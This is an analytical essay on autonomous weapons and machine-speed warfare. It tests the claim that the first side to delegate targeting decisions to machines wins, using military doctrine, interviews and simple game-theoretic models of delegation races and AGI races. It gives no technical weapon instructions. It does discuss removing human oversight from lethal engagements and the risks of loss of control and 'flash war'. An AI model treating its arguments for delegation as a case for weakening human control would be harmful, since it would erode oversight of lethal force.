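# Machine-speed engagement and the incentive to remove humans from targeting decisions first

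## The claim that the first side to delegate wins

Machine-speed engagement is combat at a pace too fast for a person to judge each decision to fire. It already happens in a few narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles seconds away from a ship. Since about 2016, some strategists in the United States and China have argued that it will spread to much of war. Some of them also argue that the first side to let machines decide when to fire will win, because an opponent who waits for human approval cannot keep up.

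In a hypothetical example of the argument, two forces have the same sensors and missiles. One force's computers detect a target, identify it and fire in ten seconds. The other force's computers are just as fast, but an officer must check and approve each shot, which adds fifty seconds. The delegating force fires six times in the minute its opponent takes to fire once. By then the opponent is acting on information that is a minute old, and it may have lost some of the launchers it meant to use. Training can shorten the officer's check slightly, but nobody can be trained to weigh a target in one second. The slower side may therefore lose even if its officers judge every target better than the machines do.

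An engagement decision here means the decision to fire on a particular target, as distinct from finding targets or putting them on a list. Delegation means letting a machine make engagement decisions without a human approving each one. A force that uses computers only for other tasks has not delegated.

### The loop and the kill chain

Strategists usually make the argument in terms of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised to describe how anyone in a fight behaves. A fighter sees something, makes sense of it, picks a response, carries it out, and then looks again at a situation that his own action has changed. If he completes the loop faster than his enemy, the enemy ends up responding to conditions that no longer hold.

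Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, described a real example in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, a conversation with the forecasters Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere. During the American advance on Baghdad in 2003, bombing knocked out Iraqi headquarters and radio links. By the time Iraqi commanders had located American troops and their orders to respond had been carried out, the Americans had moved on. The Americans gained much of their tempo by slowing the Iraqis down. The case is good evidence for the value of speed, but it doesn't support delegating decisions to machines, because people made the decisions on both sides.

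The kill chain, a narrower idea, is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. American forces usually list the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a drone detects a vehicle, an analyst pinpoints its position, a sensor keeps it in view, a staff officer matches a weapon to it, someone fires, and someone checks whether the strike destroyed it. The engagement decision comes just before the shot, and software can speed up every other step while leaving that decision to a person.

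Weapons are usually sorted into three classes by the human's role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that most drones at the front in Ukraine work this way, under remote control. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In his briefing *Ground Robotics*, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such defensive weapons and named two American air-defence systems, Aegis on ships and Patriot on land. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a practical role in the engagement. Scharre's example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and attacks enemy radars. Israel sold it to India, Turkey, South Korea and China.

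The distinction between humans "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is less sharp than the labels suggest. A sailor with a stop button and four seconds to use it is formally on the loop, but in most emergencies his presence would make little practical difference.

Scharre's briefing also lists two reasons for taking the human out, speed and loss of communications. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone can either attack under its own guidance or return without attacking. An army that delegates for that reason may not be trying to be faster than anyone, so the spread of autonomous weapons does not by itself show that a race for speed is causing it.

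### Where the claim came from

The phrase "battlefield singularity" comes from Chinese military writers, including Chen Hanghui. Futurists use "singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence outgrows human understanding, and these writers applied the word to the tempo of combat. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese defence innovation, brought the phrase into English with *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania (2017) reported that certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a point at which the human mind could no longer keep pace with machine-aided decisions. Human commanders would then be "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision.

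Much of the inspiration came from the board game Go. In the spring of 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and Kania found that the match prompted high-level seminars in the PLA. One commentary she cites likens the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison doesn't hold for speed, because Go players take turns. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, and no Go match can show what happens when one player moves six times while the other is still thinking.

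Kania, however, found no consensus in the PLA and no formal strategy for AI, and she thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely. PLA commanders tend to keep authority to themselves and bypass their subordinates to direct individual units, a habit that Chinese officers call skip-echelon command. Commanders who distrust their subordinates may welcome machines that replace those subordinates, or they may trust the machines even less. The PLA also answers to the Communist Party, which has its own reasons for caution. Kania mentions two chatbots that the technology company Tencent had just shut down after they produced remarks critical of the Party.

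An American counterpart appeared the same year, when John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) summarised the article's scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks without waiting for human decisions. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) described hyperwar as conflict so automated that it collapses the loop between decision and action. In another text, they wrote of minimising human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes" that war requires.

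Allen and Husain spoke in December 2021 to an audience at the US Defense Department's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme. According to the summary of their talk (SMA, 2021), the time for a whole OODA loop falls to near zero. That is plausible for an attack on a computer network but hard to believe for most other weapons, because the loop includes acting. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to cover ten kilometres, however quickly a computer launched it.

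In May 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, imagined competitors that "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help humans. If the Terminators turned out to make decisions faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Scharre's briefing quotes him alongside a remark made that August by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. Kendall expected other countries to build such weapons with fewer constraints, and foresaw "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't". Breaking Defense, a trade news site, presented the two men as opponents and Kendall as warning that insisting on human control might hobble the United States.

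Work wanted machines to help people decide. Breaking Defense (2017) quoted him as saying, "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit." Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) reported his remark that intelligent systems working through battlefield data would "take out some of the uncertainty around war". The article added in its own summary that success in battle would depend increasingly on making "algorithmically aided decisions faster", which still leaves the decisions to people.

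Whether fast, bad decisions beat slow, good ones depends on which is scarcer, time or ammunition. Suppose a machine fires six times a minute and picks the right target 30 per cent of the time, while an officer fires once a minute and is right 90 per cent of the time. In a one-minute fight, the machine averages 1.8 good shots and the officer 0.9. If each instead has sixty missiles and an hour, the officer averages 54 good shots and the machine 18, with the machine's other 42 missiles going into decoys, empty ground or friendly troops. The officer might not live to fire all sixty, which is a sound objection for a missile attack on a ship but a much weaker one for a campaign that lasts months and empties the stockpiles.

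### What Chinese military writers expect

Even among Chinese writers, only a minority expect the singularity. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) analysed 52 articles from Party, state and army outlets between October 2017 and December 2020. More than two-thirds came from *PLA Daily*, the official army newspaper. Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level. A minority argued that machines would eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex for them.

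Some in the majority argued on Marxist and Maoist grounds that people decide wars, whatever weapons they carry. Others argued that war aims at the will of a human enemy, or that a machine cannot match a commander's cunning and flexibility. One writer warned that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

"In command" can describe many degrees of human control. Two of the writers would have humans deploy the forces, handle the targeting, assign the missions and define success, after which the weapons would carry out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment autonomously. If the humans specify the targets only loosely, that could be almost complete delegation. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no agreement on the level at which humans should control the machines directly. Their finding that most writers want humans in command is less reassuring than it sounds, because a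 writer can hold that view and still leave the engagement decision to the weapon.

The writers were closer to the American theorists on speed. They expected AI to accelerate the whole OODA loop, and some articles predicted that decision times would fall from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Some writers thought this would favour whoever strikes first, and one called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. They also saw weaknesses in AI, including dependence on electricity and networks, corrupted data, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that these newspaper articles may not reflect official policy or the technology China is actually building.

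Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, later did a similar survey for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025). He reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 of them dealt with military AI. Some writers described a progression in which AI first advises commanders, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions from planning through to combat. A related argument, the case for delegation in its purest form, was that only another AI could defeat such an AI. But the newspaper also published warnings about weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes, and operations that outpace political leaders. Several articles advocated keeping a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

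The caution has continued. On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article favouring a model in which humans plan, AI executes, and commanders make the final decisions. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?*, drawing on a *South China Morning Post* report, gives as reasons that AI works within limits set by its programmers, cannot reflect on its own conduct, and cannot take responsibility. Official newspapers publish partly to influence readers, and their theory articles do not bind procurement offices. Still, it would be strange for the PLA leadership to tell its own officers this if it believed that the first side to delegate wins.

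### Why competition might push humans out anyway

Most of the writers and officials above want people to keep at least some targeting decisions. For the claim to come true, something has to push them to delegate against their wishes, and Scharre suggests that competition could do so.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that senior American officers strongly prefer to keep a human in the loop, although official policy does not require it. He does not think this preference will settle the matter, because armies change according to what works on the battlefield. If one army speeds up by delegating and does better, its rivals have to speed up too, even if they distrust the machines, much as firms did in stock trading. On this account, armies could all end up delegating without any of them wanting that result. In an earlier Foreign Policy essay, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre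 warned of a "flash war", in which fast machines on both sides escalate a clash before anyone can stop it.

Scharre imagines the change as a gradual expansion of existing automation. Warships have had automatic modes against incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. He imagines machine control expanding until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front, while humans, like coaches on the sideline, can change the instructions but cannot play. He thinks this might take "several decades". The notice for the interview, CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), describes the world as "hurtling" toward the singularity. The written summary by Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, describes it as "inching" there, which is closer to what Scharre said. Scharre expects strong pressure to remove humans "at least in certain kinds of scenarios",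 and he wants people to keep control of escalation.

Scharre's argument supports the first-mover claim less than it seems to. He says that an army that falls behind in speed will have to follow, but not that the army that leads will win. In both interviews he insists that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first. In the conversation with Sur and Sempere, he gives the example of Britain, which led in inventing carrier aviation but fell behind Japan and the United States because of bureaucratic squabbles. If rivals can follow quickly, competition may remove humans from the loop everywhere and leave no one better off.

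### Four propositions in one

The claim that the first side to delegate wins assumes that the human is the bottleneck, that removing the human gives a large lead, that the lead lasts, and that the lead decides the war. If each of these four assumptions has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

The human is the bottleneck only where the other steps are quick. In the example at the start, approval took fifty of the sixty seconds, so delegation made the force six times as fast. If a target instead takes twenty minutes to find and a drone needs ten minutes to reach it, the same fifty seconds are under 3 per cent of the total, and cutting them makes almost no difference. A case supports this proposition if the human step took longer than search, flight time, reloading or supply, and counts against it otherwise.

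A speed lead is the advantage a side has after it delegates targeting decisions to machines and before its rival matches or counters the move. Even where people are the slowest step, removing them may not produce a large lead, because machines make mistakes that officers would have caught, and the extra shots need ammunition and real targets. The relevant measure is the improvement in results after accounting for errors, which can be much smaller than the time saved.

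How long a lead lasts depends on how the rival responds. The rival may delegate too, and the time this takes is the matching lag. Or it may find a countermeasure, which reduces the lead without delegation, such as jamming, decoys, dispersal or armour. Scharre (2015), in testimony to the US Senate, recalled the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that gave British troops a decisive advantage in Africa over opponents who had nothing like it. European competitors soon had machine guns of their own, so the lead over them was shorter. The length of a lead also affects whether two wary rivals can both risk holding back.

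The claim that a lead decides a war is the boldest of the four, and commanders can have good reason to delegate without believing it. A captain with a missile ten seconds away wants to save his ship, whether or not doing so helps win the war. For saved ships and won engagements to decide a war, the advantage has to outweigh numbers, industry, geography, allies and the other side's will to go on. Takagi compares enthusiasts for military AI with Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist who led a school of thought in the 1920s that expected bombers alone to break an enemy's will. Defenders came to use radar and anti-aircraft guns against bombers, and by Takagi's reckoning no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone.

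## How the length of a speed lead changes the game

Game theory applies when two rival states decide whether to delegate, because the result of each state's choice depends on what the other does. The small game below illustrates how much those choices can depend on the length of a speed lead. Its payoffs are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones for any weapon, so the direction in which they change matters more than their exact values.

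### A single period

The game runs in periods, which could be weeks or years. In any period when only one side has delegated, that side gains *a* and its rival loses *a*. When both have delegated, neither is faster, so neither gains or loses *a*. Each side that has delegated also loses *c* in every period to accidents and lost control, whether or not it has a lead.

The cost *c* covers missiles wasted on decoys, fire on friendly troops and fighting that nobody ordered. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a paper on automation and nuclear deterrence, distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a malfunction or an operator's error produces an attack the state never intended. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts on purpose but doesn't realise it has crossed its adversary's red line. Delegation could cause either. A machine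 might shoot down a patrol plane by mistake, or a government might order its machines to defend a stretch of sea without knowing that its rival would treat the order as an act of war.

In each cell of the table, the first entry is side A's payoff for the period and the second is side B's.

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −*a*, *a* − *c* |
| **A delegates** | *a* − *c*, −*a* | −*c*, −*c* |

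Suppose that *a* is 3 and *c* is 1. If B holds back, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding back. If B delegates, A loses 1 by delegating and 3 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by delegating, whatever the other does. So both delegate and lose 1, although both would have had 0 by holding back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *a* is greater than *c* and *c* is greater than zero. If *c* is greater than *a*, a side loses more by delegating than it gains from the lead, and neither side delegates.

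Some people think that *c* is zero or even negative, because machines would fight more accurately than people. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes, and that algorithms might do better. If *c* is zero or negative, there is no dilemma, because both sides delegate and neither is worse off than it would have been under mutual restraint. Anyone who holds this view should favour delegation even where it brings no speed lead, so the argument with them has to be about error rates.

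### Adding time

Suppose that a side that has fallen behind eventually responds by delegating too, after a matching lag of *n* periods, and that neither side can undo delegation once it has reorganised its forces around it. Suppose also that both sides care somewhat less about later periods than the present one, with a discount factor *d* that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. A gain of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10.

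The first mover gains *a* in each of the *n* periods before its rival catches up, and it pays *c* for ever. Moving first is therefore worth

*a*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*) − *c*/(1 − *d*)

compared with a future in which both sides hold back. The sum is negative, and moving first is a mistake, whenever 1 − *d*ⁿ is smaller than *c*/*a*.

The quantity 1 − *d*ⁿ is the share of the future's total value that falls within the matching lag. If *c* is a third of *a*, the lead has to cover more than a third of that value to be worthwhile. The table gives the results for *a* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9.

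| Matching lag (periods) | Share of the future covered by the lead | Value of moving first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −7.0 |
| 2 | 19% | −4.3 |
| 3 | 27% | −1.9 |
| 4 | 34% | +0.3 |
| 12 | 72% | +11.5 |

With a lag of three periods, the first mover is 2 better off in each period of its lead than under mutual restraint. It still loses overall, because after the rival catches up, the first mover continues to lose 1 per period with no advantage to offset the loss. A four-period lag leaves the first mover slightly better off overall, and a twelve-period lag leaves it much better off.

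None of this changes the payoffs within a period, so each period is still a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that cares only about the next battle will still delegate. Restraint becomes possible because delegating today changes what the rival does later, and a government that looks far enough ahead will count that against delegating.

The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on how far ahead a government looks. If *d* is 0.99, even a lead of forty periods isn't worth having. If *d* is 0.6, moving first is worth +0.5 against a rival that catches up after a single period. A far-sighted government can also have a low *d* if it believes there is a 40 per cent chance each period that the war will end, or that it will lose power, before the next period begins. The same two states might hold back in peacetime and delegate in the first week of a war, even with the same machines and matching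 lag.

### Why restraint depends on trust

A government that holds back doesn't have to do so whatever happens. It can wait, watch its rival, and delegate only if the rival does. With a matching lag of two periods, a side that waits and is caught out loses 3 in each of those periods, which comes to 5.7 after discounting. It then pays 1 per period for ever, which adds 8.1 and brings the total loss to 13.8. The long-run choice looks like this:

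| | B waits | B delegates at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −13.8, −4.3 |
| **A delegates at once** | −4.3, −13.8 | −10, −10 |

A does best by matching what it expects B to do. If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −4.3 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets −10 by delegating and −13.8 by waiting. Delegating is therefore no longer the best choice regardless of what B does, as it was in the single period. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, in which either both sides wait or both delegate, and both sides prefer the outcome in which they wait.

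Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and all eat well. If one leaves his post to chase a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry, so a hunter who expects his companions to desert will chase a hare himself. The American political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Because no institution can make and enforce law among states, he wrote, policies that bring mutual rewards if others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not". He thought this could leave every state worse off even if all of them were content with things as they were.

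The amount of trust that restraint requires follows from the table. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will wait. By waiting, A can expect to lose 13.8 × (1 − *p*). By delegating at once, it can expect to lose 4.3 × *p* + 10 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 3.8/8.1, or about 47 per cent, and above that level A should wait. For any lag, the level is

(*a* − *c*)(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(*c* *d*ⁿ)

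which gives about 22 per cent for a lag of one period, 47 per cent for two and 74 per cent for three. For four periods the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so no amount of trust is enough.

A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back should do the same if it could catch up in two periods, but delegate at once if it would need three. Holding back is also easier to justify when the machines are more dangerous. If *c* rises from 1 to 1.5, the confidence in its rival's restraint that a side needs to hold back at a lag of two periods falls from 47 to 23 per cent.

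Jervis reached similar conclusions about states in general. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when mutual hostility would harm them badly, and when each expects the other to cooperate. In the delegation game, these conditions correspond to a small or short lead, a high *c* and a high *p*.

His best-known idea, the security dilemma, makes the last of them hard to meet. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on his work, quotes his definition, in which "many of the means" a state uses to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". It also describes his spiral model, in which states that want only security can drive each other into competition.

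A state can prepare to delegate by developing and testing the software without giving it authority to fire. This shortens the time the state would need to catch up if its rival delegated first, so the rival has less to gain from doing so and restraint becomes more stable. But the tests, factories and exercises look much the same as preparations for moving first, and they may reduce the rival's confidence in the state's restraint by more than they reduce its temptation to move first.

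Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defence has the advantage and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A gun that can only shoot down missiles heading for its own ship does little harm to a rival that has no plans to attack the ship. Software that lets a swarm of drones pick its own targets can help a country invade as well as resist an invasion. The game treats every gain by one side as an equal loss to the other, an assumption that fits the swarm much better than the gun.

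### Catching up without delegating

So far, the slower side could end a lead only by delegating. It might instead find a countermeasure, such as jamming, and avoid the cost *c*.

Suppose that B has delegated and A can cancel B's lead within three periods without delegating. A then loses 3 in each of those periods, a discounted total of 8.1. If A had delegated at once, it would have lost 1 per period forever, a discounted total of 10. If B has not delegated and can cancel a lead equally fast, A would lose 1.9 overall by delegating first. A does best by not delegating whatever B does, so it doesn't need to trust B.

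The slower side loses less by countering than by delegating when 1 − *d*ⁿ is smaller than *c*/*a*, the same inequality as before, but with *n* now standing for the time the countermeasure takes. If the countermeasure takes four periods instead of three, the slower side loses 10.3 by waiting for it, and delegating, which loses 10, becomes slightly better. A state with good engineers and a supply of cheap decoys may therefore be able to ignore a rival's delegation where a less inventive state would have to copy it. The use of drones in Ukraine provides a good deal of evidence about how long countermeasures take in practice.

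However, this comparison leaves out the cost of the countermeasure. If jammers and decoys cost more than about 1.9 in total, delegating becomes the better reply again. Jamming can also backfire, because losing radio links is itself a reason to delegate.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can undo delegation. A side wouldn't want to undo it if its rival had delegated too, because that would give the rival a lead. But if the rival had only found a countermeasure, the side could gain a net 2 per period for three periods, about 5.4 in all, then put people back in charge and stop incurring *c*. Moving first would then be worthwhile even though the lead was short. The assumption is reasonable for an army that has dismissed its drone pilots and redesigned its units around machines, but much less so for a warship whose captain can turn an automatic mode on and off.

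### A lead that ends the war

In the game so far, a lead brings steady gains but never wins the war. Those who say that the first side to delegate wins have a decisive victory in mind. Suppose that the leading side has a 2 per cent chance of outright victory in each period of its lead, and that victory is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. That chance has an expected value of 2 per period, so *a* rises from 3 to about 5. The figure is approximate because the end of the war also ends the later payoffs.

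For moving first to be worthwhile, the lead now needs to cover only a fifth of the future instead of a third. Moving first is worth −0.5 if the rival catches up after two periods and about +3.5 if it takes three. The longest lag at which restraint can hold therefore falls from three periods to two, and even at two, a side needs to be about 94 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. If the chance of victory is 10 per cent per period, moving first is worthwhile even against a rival that catches up after one period.

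The first-mover claim is therefore coherent even if leads are short, provided that a short lead has a real chance of deciding the war. The dispute is then about how large that chance is. It could easily be large in a missile exchange that lasts an afternoon. In a war between big countries with armies in depth and factories out of reach, 2 per cent a month might be an overestimate.

Fear of a decisive first move can also make that move more likely. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described this problem, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

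The same reasoning can undermine restraint in the delegation game. With the original payoffs and a lag of three periods, a side holds back only if it is at least 74 per cent confident that the other will too. Suppose A sees only a 10 per cent chance that B's leaders are determined to delegate, but a further 20 per cent chance that they would rather hold back and will delegate because they distrust A. A is then only 70 per cent confident that B will hold back, so A delegates, and B takes this as proof that its distrust was justified. With a lag of two periods, A would hold back despite the same suspicions.

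Horowitz and colleagues quote Schelling's condition for a stable nuclear balance, which was that neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. A first strike that prevents any reply is equivalent to a matching lag that never ends, so moving first would be worth 20 with the original payoffs. By this standard, a fast conventional force is most dangerous when it could destroy the headquarters, bases and laboratories its enemy would need to catch up.

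In "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article on autonomous weapons and deterrence in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Horowitz examined how the weapons' faster operation and weaker human control over battlefield choices might affect arms races, crises and wartime escalation. He also stressed uncertainty, since nobody knows the limits of what the weapons could do and outsiders cannot see how they are programmed. A state that cannot tell how fast its rival's machines are, or what they will do in a crisis, has little basis for estimating *a*, *c* or *n*.

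In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes how speed could put pressure on nuclear-armed governments. They may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about using their nuclear weapons. That fear could lead them to plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or to authorise subordinates in advance to launch. He adds that governments' perceptions matter more here than the facts. People under time pressure also tend to base their judgements on quick impressions.

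Horowitz also gives good reasons for doubt. Armed forces want weapons that work and dislike losing control of them. War plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. He says the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim, but he expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. This fits the game, because a state whose weapons would survive is very hard to defeat outright, which puts most of the prize of 100 out of its rival's reach.

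### Formal models of AI races

Several researchers have recently built formal models in which the size of the winner's advantage determines whether rivals can risk restraint. The models describe the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most or all tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it. The results apply only by analogy to weapons that choose their own targets.

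*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, offers the closest parallel. In its game, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning is *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When it is less than *c*, the game has two stable outcomes, as the assurance game does.

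Suppose the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of winning and first place is worth 10 more than second. A country that accelerates alone then gains 2 on average. If each country loses 1 from the shared danger, both accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If each loses 3, both can stay at the baseline as long as each expects the other to do so.

When the danger is shared, a country whose rival has accelerated suffers it anyway and loses nothing further by joining in. In the delegation game, each side suffers only from its own machines, so a high enough *c* will keep a side from delegating even when its rival has. Real weapons accidents probably fall between these two cases. An army suffers from its own friendly fire, but a clash that machines escalate by mistake would hurt both sides.

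Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when that chance is low, because the returns from ordinary progress then matter more. They note that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma collapses if both players know which round is the last. Each will defect in that round, when nobody can punish it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Restraint in war likewise requires that neither side can be sure when the fighting will end.

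*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to superintelligence. It argues that a race would risk a war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power at home, so states would race only if they expected their rivals to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. For the example to fit their argument, a lone racer must get 2 and the state it leaves behind 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above 11 per cent. The threshold is so low because they assume that even the winner of a race gains very little.

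*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Four situations, called worlds, can result. In "preemption" both states race, and in "safe harmony" both pause. In "trust" either outcome is stable. In "subversion" the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it.

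In their formulas, a smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If the winner takes everything, a pause between two equally capable states with fairly good information becomes stable when the loss from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, that threshold falls to about 0.8. A shorter speed lead has a similar effect in the delegation game because it also reduces what the winner can gain.

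The other way to make restraint attractive is to make a race more dangerous. In another RAND study of competition over AGI, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) adds cumulative existential and systemic risks to the model and finds that conditions for cooperation can then appear. In all four studies, restraint is rational largely because a race could end in catastrophe. An army that delegates engagement decisions risks dead civilians, lost ships and perhaps a wider war, but seldom the survival of humanity. Because *c* is smaller on the battlefield, the case for restraint there depends more on leads being short.

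### Unequal rivals, secrecy and mistakes

The delegation game assumes identical sides, which real rivals seldom are. Suppose that A could match B after one period but B would need twelve to match A. A would gain 11.5 by moving first, while B would lose 7. A therefore has an incentive to delegate, and B, knowing this, has no reason to wait for A to do so, so restraint breaks down even when only one side is slow to match the other.

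The stronger state in a race may still do badly. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, simulated thirty years of competition in autonomous weapons between two fictitious countries. One had the stronger economy and armed forces, a technological head start and stricter ethical standards. The other was weaker but growing faster, and had fewer scruples about removing human control. When an arms race broke out, the stronger country lost more often than it won.

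Wilmes also tested an agreement to limit the weapons' autonomy. The agreement prevented few of the races, because the countries competed on the number of weapons once they could no longer compete on quality. The simulation left out fighting, so winning meant having the more effective arsenal. Its parameters covered wide ranges drawn from the literature and expert interviews. The results give more support to the claim that limiting autonomy can shift a race to another kind of competition than to the claim that strong countries should expect to lose.

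Secrecy lengthens a lead by delaying the rival's response. In the delegation game, a rival notices delegation immediately, but in practice outside observers often can't tell whether a person or a program fired a missile. If B needs two periods to notice that A has delegated and two more to follow, the effective lag is four periods, and A's payoff from moving first rises from −4.3 to +0.3. Inspections that revealed delegation sooner could therefore make restraint worthwhile, even if the weapons stayed the same.

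Katzke and Futerman think that such verification could work for superintelligence even if far from perfect, because building superintelligence would probably require enormous data centres that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, since military and civilian uses look nearly the same and inspectors might learn secrets that endanger the inspected state. Delegation is particularly hard to verify because the difference between a drone that needs human permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a single software setting, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

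Poor detection can also produce false alarms. A side that wrongly concludes that its rival has delegated targeting decisions to machines will do so in response, and the rival will then see that it has and follow. Waiting longer for proof reduces this risk but lengthens the lead a real cheat would have.

Governments can also misjudge how long a lead will last. Suppose both believe a lead would last twelve periods when it would really last two. Each expects to gain 11.5 by moving first, so each would delegate even if it fully trusted the other to wait. If one delegates before the other, it loses 4.3 and its rival loses 13.8. If they delegate at the same time, each loses 10. Had they estimated the lead accurately, both could have waited and lost nothing, provided each was at least 47 per cent sure that the other would wait.

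## Ship and air defence, where machines already fire within seconds

Armed forces have delegated some engagement decisions in ship and air defence for more than forty years, so the first-mover claim can be tested against that record. The U.S. Navy installed its first Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds incoming missiles and fires at them by itself, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to its fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* lists 24 allied nations that also use it.

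### The time budget

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. If a ship's radar detects one at that distance and an officer needs 20 seconds to judge it, 80 seconds remain to shoot it down. If the radar detects ten at once, the officer needs 200 seconds to judge them one by one, and five reach the ship before he has judged them.

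In practice he has less than 100 seconds, because the ship's own interceptors take time to launch and fly. If that takes 40 seconds, he can judge only three missiles. Adding officers would solve this problem, since four working side by side could judge twelve. But a missile that skims the sea stays below the radar's horizon for longer. If the radar first detects it at 15 kilometres, 50 seconds remain, leaving only 10 for judgment. Adding officers would not help then, because each judgment takes 20 seconds. A computer that takes one second per missile could judge all ten just in time.

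Delegation is easiest to justify when the warning time is shorter than the time a person needs to make a single decision. An essay in War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as an example of a task in which keeping a human in the loop can make the results worse. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at current speeds "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, quotes him to show that this pressure is not new.

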